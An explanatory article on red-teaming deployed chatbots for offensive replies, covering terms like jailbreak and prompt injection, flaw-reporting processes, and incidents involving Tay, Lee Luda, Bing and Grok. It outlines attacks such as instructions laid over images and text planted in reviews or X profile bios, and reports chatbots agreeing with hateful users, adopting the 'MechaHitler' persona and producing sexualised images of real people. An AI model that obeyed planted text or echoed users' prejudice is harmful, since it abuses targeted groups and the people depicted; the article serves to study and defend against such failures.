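# Red-teaming chatbots for offensive or policy-violating replies, and reporting what is found

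## What is red-teaming a chatbot for offensive replies?

Red-teaming a chatbot means deliberately trying to make it fail so that the people who run it learn of its faults before the public does, or soon after. Testers look for many kinds of failure, from leaked data to help with weapons, but much of the work concerns offensive replies, which include abuse, hatred, sexual content and anything else the company prohibits. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that users may provoke such replies on purpose or by accident, and that red teams try to do so first. Testers then report what they find to the company, much as security researchers report software bugs.

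In an invented example, a tester poses as a customer of an online furniture shop and complains to its chatbot about a late sofa. The chatbot apologises. The tester jokes about the delay, coaxes a joke in return, and over several messages steers the chat into mutual teasing. When she asks what it thinks of customers who complain, it replies, "People who whine this much about a sofa deserve the floor." She takes a screenshot, but nobody can tell from that alone whether she has found a defect in the language model, a careless line in the shop's instructions, or a reply so rare that nobody will ever see it again.

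### The parts that shape a reply

The chatbot on the shop's page has several parts. The main one is a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers also train the model to be polite and to decline certain requests. If the model is still fairly likely to produce insults after a stretch of banter, the fault is in the model, and other businesses that use the same model may have the same problem.

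Before the customer types anything, the shop gives the chatbot a system prompt. These standing instructions, which customers usually can't see, set the chatbot's name, tone and limits. An instruction to be cheeky and match the customer's mood would largely explain the insult. The model also receives the conversation so far each time it produces a reply, so the teasing is part of the text it continues. The chatbot might have answered the tester's last question politely if it had been asked in a new conversation.

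Many products add filters, separate programs that screen the customer's message or the chatbot's reply. A filter that catches slurs and threats may well let through a sentence that is merely rude. Product settings determine which version of the model runs, how much randomness the software allows, how strict the filters are, and what happens when a filter flags something.

That last setting mattered at a public test in August 2024, which McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe in *To Err is AI*. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and replies. When WildGuard flagged something, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. The organisers could have had it return a fixed refusal instead. They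 discovered only while processing reports that their arrangement was more permissive than they had expected and made the system easier to trick. Many reports reflected the arrangement directly or indirectly, but participants could not see it, and its effects would have looked to them like a failure of the model.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that an attack that succeeds against a bare model may fail against the finished product. They add that a tester who ignores the filters, databases and other ordinary software around the model will miss weaknesses that an attacker could use. The product also affects how much a failure matters. The same model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and the second use carries far more risk.

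### The working vocabulary

A policy violation is a reply that the company's own rules forbid, whether or not those rules are published. The sofa insult violates the shop's policy if the shop requires courtesy, but it may not violate the policy of the firm that built the model, which may forbid hatred and threats but not rudeness. If a developer hasn't stated how it intends the model to behave, testers have no standard for judging a reply. McGregor and colleagues addressed this problem by writing new documentation for OLMo before their event.

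A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts pictures and text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over an image. Strictly speaking, the sofa tester didn't use a jailbreak, since the chatbot never refused her anything.

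In prompt injection, a third party rather than the user writes the offending text and plants it somewhere the chatbot will read, and the chatbot wrongly obeys it as an instruction. In Microsoft's example, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and an assistant that summarises email shows its owner a malicious link. In the furniture shop, a planted product review could make the chatbot insult a customer who had done nothing to invite it. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two terms. The Microsoft team filed the picture attack under "LLM Prompt Injection", a heading in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, although the user wrote the instruction.

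Attack success rate is the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced the forbidden result. If the tester repeats her conversation 200 times and a colleague marks 14 of the final replies as insulting, the rate is 7 per cent. The evaluator can be a person, a list of banned words, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. The choice can change the rate, since a word list would probably pass the sofa reply as harmless. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) object that most research focuses on benchmarks and success rates and neglects how people chose the prompts and defined harm. They interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate the prompt collections used to measure these rates.

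A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of faults that fall within published rules. At the DEF CON bug bounty, participants filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. Triage means sorting incoming reports by validity, scope and severity to decide which to handle and in what order. The DEF CON panel checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. It returned most reports to participants after the quick check, commonly because they showed a single instance of a kind of failure that the developers already knew about.

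### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

The terms for what the tester found are less settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form and draws on a survey of 12 existing systems, defines four terms. The last column applies them to the sofa case.

| Term | Definition | In the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The chatbot tends to insult customers after friendly teasing |
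| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A real customer receives the insult |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the word | The output filter ignores rudeness |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; security professionals use the word for software security threats | A prankster can plant a review that sets off insults to other shoppers |

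Hazard and vulnerability have the same core definition here, but different professions use them. Flaw is the widest term because it requires neither an attacker nor a victim. Its definition is nearly identical to an older definition of vulnerability from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle software vulnerabilities, except that the CERT/CC definition covers only violations of a security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts the CERT/CC wording. The tester's exchange is hard to classify using the table. It broke the shop's policy, which makes it an incident on a literal reading, but no real customer was involved.

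Other definitions of vulnerability are stricter. The standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, managed by the American non-profit MITRE, defines one as a weakness that someone can exploit, damaging the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that many serious reports of biased behaviour don't meet this definition. The definition used by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre requires an attacker. The Centre also uses "flaw" for only one type of vulnerability, as *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) relates, which is the reverse of the FLARE-AI usage.

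An insult about a sofa leaks no data and takes no service offline. Harm also doesn't require an attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that language models had made up. There was no attack, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed.

Randomness causes a further difficulty. An ordinary software vulnerability typically comes from an error in the code, and an engineer can usually reproduce it. A language model has no clear line between exploited and unexploited states, and its makers and users expect some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare it to a spam filter. The filter's maker learns almost nothing from one missed message and may learn little even from thousands, whereas an easy way to get past the filter is well worth reporting. Some failures, though, are so bad that a developer will not accept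 them even once.

Suppose the sofa conversation ends in an insult once in 100 independent tries. An engineer who repeats it ten times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 10) of seeing ten polite replies, and may close the report because he could not reproduce the insult. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one insult. At the same rate, the chatbot of a shop with 50,000 such conversations a month would insult about 500 customers.

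*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) notes that adjusting the system can also change its outputs, which makes consistent assessment even harder. So "flaw" is the better word for offensive replies, because it requires only a policy and a way to break it. A persuasive report of a flaw shows a pattern, which a single screenshot rarely does.

### From war games to chatbots

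The practice of appointing someone to take the other side is much older than computers. Gillespie and colleagues repeat a suggestion that it dates to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic church established the Devil's Advocate to question the merits of candidates for sainthood. There are two explanations for the colour red. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues attribute it to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War exercises. The phrase itself is American in either case, and the US military used it formally as early as the 1960s, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

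Computer security specialists adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed similar exercises for AI, and Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year. That team began with conventional security holes and inputs that fool classifiers. Offensive text later became a larger part of its work, and so did products built around language models after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content. That October, a US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs".

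Researchers disagree about what red-teaming has lost or gained as it has changed. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it once questioned a whole plan, ideally before anyone built anything, and now only looks for faults in finished models. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want closer ties with security teams, which have formal rules of engagement and practice at imitating realistic adversaries. They also warn those teams that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, found no agreement on scope, method or what to disclose, and concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater".

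Red-teaming is also still associated with attackers. That fits the planted review, but an angry customer who trades sarcasm with the chatbot could run into the sofa flaw without meaning to attack it. Bullwinkel and colleagues account for this by having their testers play ordinary users as well as adversaries.

### From discovery to fix

A report about a chatbot follows roughly the same route as a software vulnerability report. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

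Before the sofa tester reports what she found, she should repeat the conversation and count the insults. The right recipient depends on which part of the system is at fault, and she probably can't tell. The shop controls the system prompt, but another company may have built the model and a third may supply the filter. CERT/CC's scheme includes a coordinator for such cases, an outside body that can pass a report between the companies.

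Whoever receives the report checks its accuracy and ranks it against the others in the queue. How it is handled depends largely on whether the company treats harmful replies as reportable faults. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that vendors' published policies are inconsistent on this point.

Fixing a problem may take only a new line in the system prompt or a stricter filter. If the fault lies in the model, the model may need retraining, which can be expensive, can worsen its performance on innocent requests, and may not be feasible, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cautions.

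The last two phases differ for a chatbot. Makers of ordinary software often publish a notice so that customers know to install the fix. A chatbot usually runs on a company's own servers, so the company can change it without telling anyone. Outsiders generally cannot see which version they are using, and they can no longer reproduce a fault once it is fixed, as Cattell and colleagues observe. If the tester gets a polite answer a month later, the shop may have fixed its chatbot, but a chatbot that produces one insult in 100 tries would most likely have given her a polite answer anyway.

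## Why do deployed chatbots produce offensive replies?

A chatbot produces polite and offensive replies the same way, by predicting likely next words. An offensive reply can therefore originate in the writing the model learned from, in the later training that shaped how it responds, or in anything that the user, the company running the chatbot or a web page has added to the conversation. Most of the well-known failures combined at least two of these causes.

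### Instigators, yea-sayers and impostors

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sorts harmful replies by the chatbot's role in the harm. It covers "end-to-end" chatbots, which learn to converse from example conversations directly.

In the Instigator effect, the chatbot produces the harmful content itself. Whether the content is harmful can depend on the audience. For example, one chatbot read out a newspaper story declaring Santa Claus dead, which is inappropriate for children.

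In the Yea-sayer effect, the user says something hateful and the chatbot agrees or fails to object. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but offensive as an answer to a hateful message. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women" with a sad face. Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that reflected users' phrases back to them without understanding them.

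The Impostor effect occurs when a chatbot responds as if it were competent in a situation where bad advice can injure someone. In one study, a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks he could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and he concluded that he could drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death. Siri's answer wasn't rude, so a filter for offensive language would not have blocked it.

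### Abusive text in the training data

Developers need huge amounts of text to train a model, and much of what people write is abusive. Chat models often learn from Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which models repeated and amplified the derogatory associations in such data. If a group's name often appears beside contemptuous words in the training text, the model learns that such words are likely to follow the name.

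Lee Luda is one of the clearest public examples of a deployed chatbot producing offensive replies. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, gave the chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old female student and released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It had learned its language from 10 billion conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. It drew more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Users posted screenshots of replies saying that it hated Black people, that lesbians were creepy, and that it would rather die than have a disability.

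Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda on 11 January 2021. PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started 'really hating' lesbians* (2021) quotes the company's apology, which said that the remarks did not reflect the company's thinking and described Luda as "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people". Luda had already learned from billions of messages between real people. Those messages are a likelier source of its offensive remarks than the inexperience the apology suggests, although an outsider cannot trace a particular remark to a particular message.

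Some users had also steered Luda into sexually explicit conversations, and DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* described the chatbot as "effectively hijacked". Koreans argued over whether to blame those users or the company. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the car-sharing firm Socar, said Scatter Lab should have guarded against hate speech before launch, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases.

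Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, could pick up abuse from its conversations as well as from the public data it was trained on. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay recorded its conversations so that it could adapt to individual users. Within hours, Tay was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own. Motherboard described it as Holocaust-denying and "Hitler-loving". Microsoft silenced it within 16 hours. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the launch.

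Lee also pointed to XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that had talked with 15 million people in China without meeting the same abuse. The comparison suggests that Tay's audience mattered. It is less useful as a defence, because a chatbot that picks up phrases from strangers will also pick up their slurs, and Twitter was already known for abuse in 2016.

Cleaning the training data only partly solves the problem. Dinan and colleagues report an experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), who tested a simple model trained on filtered conversations. The model produced less offensive text unprompted, but when users abused it, some of its replies still came across as flirtatious and others were retaliatory. Filtering can thus reduce the Instigator effect while leaving the Yea-sayer effect in place, because a chatbot can object to a hateful remark only if some part of the system detects that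 it is hateful.

### Agreement, engagement and invented characters

After initial training, developers commonly ask people to compare possible replies, then adjust the model towards the replies those people prefer. People often prefer to be told they are right, so a model that learns this preference too strongly will agree with users even when they express prejudice.

Morgan Clark's team at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 exchanges with six AI systems to see how they responded to antisemitism and extremism. Anthropic's Claude scored about 80 out of 100 and the others around 50 or lower. At a conference in March 2026, Clark suggested that most systems learn to give agreeable and satisfying answers, whereas Claude checks its replies against a set of principles, according to Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows*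 (2026). She may be right, but the scores can't establish it because the six systems also differ in their training data, filters and standing instructions. The team also withheld full marks from a bare refusal, so a low score may mean only that a chatbot declined without arguing.

A second ADL test, run the same month, suggests that eagerness to agree is not the whole cause. Researchers put eight questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in English and Persian and collected 800 replies. One question asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a slur in common use in Persian. Jewish Insider's *AI models more lax with antisemitism when engaging in Persian* (2026) reports that the models mostly treated it as a neutral political question. English replies rejected antisemitic claims more firmly. Eagerness to agree should appear in both languages, so the difference seems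 to come at least partly from weaker recognition of the slur in Persian or from safety training done mainly in English. Eight questions are too few to tell which, but the replies show that Yea-sayer failures can occur without any trickery by the user.

Dinan and colleagues had already noticed that developers judged chatbots on how human or engaging they seemed, and that none of the usual metrics measured harm to users. A developer who selects for lively conversation may therefore select for a ruder chatbot without noticing.

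A chatbot's persona can also make offensive replies more likely. A model instructed to play a character writes as that kind of speaker would, and a cheeky student talks differently from a bank clerk. Tay imitated an American millennial and Luda a Korean undergraduate, so both could be informal. Sheng and colleagues (2021), cited by Dinan and colleagues, found that changing a chatbot's persona changed how harmful its replies were, and that personas from historically marginalised groups reduced harmful replies. Users can assign characters too, and a chatbot playing a villain is likely to say harmful things.

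### Long conversations

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of insulting a customer after a polite message, and a 1 in 20 chance after an exchange of ten teasing messages. Some of those ten are the chatbot's own jokes, which also become part of its input and help raise the chance of an insult.

Microsoft ran into this problem in February 2023, when it gave a limited group of testers a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, the company reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". Microsoft gave no examples but offered two causes: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking.

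The post said that this took "a lot of prompting" and that most readers would never see it. In a follow-up, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply, and began clearing the earlier conversation after each session. It also said that about 1 per cent of conversations had run to 50 or more messages. Fifty messages is roughly 25 questions, well past the point where the trouble began. Although 1 per cent is a small share, conversations of that length are not unusual for a search engine.

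Limiting session length fits Microsoft's diagnosis, since a model cannot imitate a quarrel that is no longer in its input. But both causes were what Microsoft believed about its own system, and the follow-up included no count of bad replies before and after the limit. Shorter sessions also give hostile users less time to try to provoke bad replies, so a drop in complaints would not have shown which cause was responsible.

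### Posts and web pages the model reads

Many chatbots now search the web or read social media before they answer. The software adds whatever it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question and the company's instructions, and the model may imitate that text instead of reporting it.

In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, a version of the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about an earlier scandal, and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and followed that. xAI described both faults in a statement that Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced on his blog, and it adjusted Grok's instructions. The surname answer did not require a hostile user, because Grok took it from public discussion of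 an earlier offensive reply.

In August 2026, people deliberately exploited the same weakness by writing text into the biographies on their X profiles. Grok then posted offensive messages, including an obscene accusation against Musk, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). This resembles the planted review in the furniture shop. Profile text looks like information about a person, but if a model treats it as an instruction, every account holder can in effect write part of the system prompt.

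That same month, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with its search results, gave racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people, according to Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. This case is harder to explain than the previous one because the summaries may have repeated prejudiced web pages, accepted a premise built into the question, or drawn on associations from the model's training. An engineer cannot tell which happened from the offensive answer alone, and would need to see the pages that the search returned and run the same question without them.

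### Changed instructions

Grok's worst written replies followed changes that xAI had shipped. In May 2025, its replies began to mention a nonexistent genocide of white people in South Africa whatever the topic, and also included Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt and promised extra checks, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

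Two months later, late on 7 July, xAI released an update that restored old instructions. The next day, someone using a fake account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Tufekci (2025) recounts in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* that Grok linked the surname to Jewish radicals, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with them, and adopted the name MechaHitler, after a video game villain. In some other threads, Grok posted Nazi references without being asked. It also insulted Turkey's president, and Maginative reported that Turkey blocked some of its content.

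xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening. The Grok account announced that the company had acted to block hate speech before posting, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A longer one came at the end of the week, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. xAI had run ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see when a fault disappears. The tests led to three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

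The company concluded that these lines together made Grok set aside its "core values" to hold a user's interest and reinforce whatever opinions were already in the thread, including hate speech. Bing had drifted towards its users' tone without being instructed to, but Grok was instructed to do so on a network where strangers write most of the thread.

xAI's account is far more specific than Microsoft's or Scatter Lab's, and the mechanism is believable. But xAI ran the tests itself, on a configuration that outsiders could not rerun. According to a copy of its statement on a personal page that credits xAI (2025), the company also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Ablation can't show that, because if removing a line stops the abuse, it follows only that the line was necessary. Another model given the same line might not have produced abusive replies.

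Tufekci puts more weight on the training data. Musk had asked his followers to send "divisive facts" for training Grok, and their replies included conspiracy theories about Jews. She also points to a different instruction, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Her opinion column reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish whether xAI used the submissions or how much they mattered. Her account is compatible with xAI's. xAI's tests are the best available evidence of what triggered the July posts, but they don't explain why the model could produce such material so readily.

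xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

### Requests that nobody had blocked

The image scandal that began at the end of 2025 had a simpler cause. X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them, and it often did. Some of the people pictured were children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and says that X restricted the feature only on 8 January. It cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than two every second. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000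 or more.

This fits none of the three effects neatly. The user supplied the harmful intention, as in the Yea-sayer effect, but Grok did far more than agree.

X first put the responsibility on users, in a statement from its safety account to which it referred the BBC (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes*). Musk later suggested that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" could produce unexpected results and said that his company fixed such bugs at once (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026). The evidence is against this as an explanation of the scandal. Vergnolle notes that simple text prompts were enough, so users did not need to hack anything. Results produced at a rate of some 200,000 pictures a day are also hard to call unexpected.

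On 14 January xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users, as reported in Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). According to Taylor Wessing, the limits reportedly covered the public Grok account but not the separate Grok Assistant, and the next morning users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

By then regulators were involved. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. X could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In February Ofcom also set out limits on how far the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots, and in October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks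 regulation. Authorities in Malaysia and Indonesia also acted.

The European Commission began its own investigation in late January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them. In December, as an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle was still asking whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce existing ones.

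### Which failures needed an attacker, and which could a test have caught?

The table gives a judgement on each main case. Any test looks easier to design in hindsight, and only the companies know what they tried.

| Case | What set it off | Could a test before release have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Hostile users, organised according to Microsoft | Probably, if a few testers had spent a day feeding it abuse |
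| Lee Luda, 2021 | Talk about minorities; some users also sought sexual chat | Very probably, with direct questions about minority groups |
| Bing, 2023 | Long sessions, often with provocation | Only if testers kept going past 15 questions |
| Grok, May 2025 | Almost any topic | Almost certainly, if anyone had tested the altered prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Inflammatory threads, and sometimes no provocation | Probably, by replaying hostile threads under the revived instructions |
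| Grok images, 2025–26 | Plain requests | Almost certainly, with a handful of photographs |
| Grok profiles, August 2026 | Text that users planted on purpose | Possibly, if testers treated profiles as untrusted |

Only Tay and the profile trick depended on people who set out to make the chatbot misbehave, and even with Tay this took little skill. Companies have a reason to call such people attackers, since the word shifts some of the blame onto them and implies that they are rare. But Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5 and 30 per cent of what users say to chatbots is abusive. At that rate, if each of Lee Luda's 750,000 users had sent a single message, between 37,500 and 225,000 of those messages would have been abusive. Testing a public chatbot only with polite messages therefore leaves out some of what its users will send.

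The harder problem is deciding when a test is out of date. In its letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office asked xAI whether its evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July 2025 had shown any warning signs. According to xAI, the change that caused the July posts went live on 7 July. Grok could have passed every test on 4 July and still praised Hitler on 8 July, because its instructions had changed in between. To catch that failure, xAI would have had to run the tests again on 7 July, even though the code change probably looked minor.

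## When does an offensive reply count as a safety failure?

Grok's praise of Hitler was clearly a failure because it was insulting, xAI disowned it, and it could encourage hostility towards Jews. Most reports are harder to judge because offensiveness, policy violation and harm often don't occur together. A reply is offensive if people who read it feel insulted or disgusted. It violates policy if the company's rules forbid it. It is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off (frightened, humiliated, injured, turned away from a flat) or makes that appreciably more likely.

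The term "safety failure" fits harmful replies best. But companies mostly act on policy violations, because a tester and an engineer can both check a reply against a written rule.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, contains short sample exchanges marked as compliant or as violations. The examples below come from the October 2025 version, except for the careers advice, which is invented. The judgements about offence and harm are rough.

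| Reply | Offensive? | Against OpenAI's rules? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line, on request | To some people | No | No |
| An antisemitic slogan from the 1930s, quoted and criticised for a lesson | The slogan is | No | Unlikely |
| The same slogan, described only as common at the time | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A cheerful flat-share advert that excludes white people | The tone is friendly | Yes | Yes, to the people it shuts out |
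| Kindly careers advice that steers a girl from engineering to nursing | Many readers would not notice | Probably | Possibly, if thousands of girls receive it |
| An explicit love scene between adults, on request | To some people | Yes | Rarely |

OpenAI gives different verdicts on two replies that contain the same slogan. It accepts the one in which the chatbot identifies the slogan as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. Checking replies against a list of banned words would give the same result for both.

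A polite stereotype is the easiest of these for a tester to miss. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models passages in African American English and standard American English and asked them to judge the writers. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, to convict them more often. When asked about Black people directly, the same models could be complimentary. Training on human preferences had suppressed the open insults but not the hidden prejudice, so a tester who looked only for rude words would have passed the models.

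### Rules for the model and rules for the customer

Some of a developer's rules govern how the model replies, and others govern what customers may do with it. OpenAI, for example, covers replies in its Model Spec and customer use in separate usage policies. A tester who reports that she persuaded a chatbot to write racist abuse may have shown only that she broke the usage policy, unless the company also expects the model to decline.

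OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the ranks from the top are root, system, developer, user and guideline. The ban on content that demeans people for their race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic is a root rule, which nobody can override in any conversation. The rule against erotica and extreme gore is at system level, so OpenAI can make exceptions but customers can't override it. Gratuitous abuse of individuals falls under a user-level rule, and profanity falls under a guideline about professional tone.

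OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the two lowest ranks, guidelines and user-level rules, differ. The mood of a conversation can shift a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. A chatbot may therefore swear in reply to a user who swears, but it may insult her only if she asks it to. If the furniture shop's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, its remark about customers deserving the floor would break the rule on insults, because neither an instruction to be cheeky nor ten teasing messages is a request for abuse.

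Other developers draw the lines differently. Anthropic's usage policy, as updated in September 2025, bars customers from using Claude to promote hatred, harass or humiliate people, or produce sexually explicit material. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude itself should behave, has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including child sexual abuse material and help towards weapons of mass destruction. The constitution leaves ordinary offensive speech to judgement, and users can ask Claude for crude language or harsh criticism.

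Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans hate speech, harassment, insulting others and content made for sexual gratification, though Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 is much looser in style. xAI asks people to obey the law and avoid harming anyone, and specifically bans pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children.

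These rules can lead to opposite judgments of the same comic insult. In OpenAI's example, a user describes himself as a short, balding computer science professor and asks for a roast, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. Google's ban on insulting others, read literally, would cover the same joke, though Google presumably didn't have in mind users who ask to be mocked.

Companies also have internal rules, which outsiders seldom see. In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, approved by the company's legal, policy and engineering staff, that set out what its chatbots could say. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. It banned hate speech in general but allowed statements demeaning people for protected characteristics, and one answer it listed as acceptable argued that Black people were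 less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta had not revised other passages questioned by Reuters when the story ran.

Until then, a tester who reported a flirtatious reply to a 13-year-old could have been reporting behavior the company had approved, even though the reply would have been harmful. A company can use its internal rules to check whether its chatbot works as intended, but someone still has to ask whether the intended behavior is acceptable.

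### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI's position has moved most on sexual content. In May 2024 its rules grouped erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as "Not Safe For Work", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. The rules asked whether content would be appropriate in a professional setting, which is a test of offence. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users freedom to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions" while it kept guardrails against real harm. By October 2025 it ranked the four categories differently, with slurs against protected groups at the top and swearing at the bottom.

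That same October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. The company was already under scrutiny over the chatbot's effects on its users (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). OpenAI planned to launch the mode in the first quarter of 2026 (Thubron, *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*), but delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in late March (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). In early September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and the restrictions still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

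So an explicit love scene between adults remains a violation in ChatGPT, but a similar scene may be intended behavior in Grok, which Thubron describes as famous for its "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. If OpenAI had gone ahead, the same text would no longer have been a violation for some ChatGPT users.

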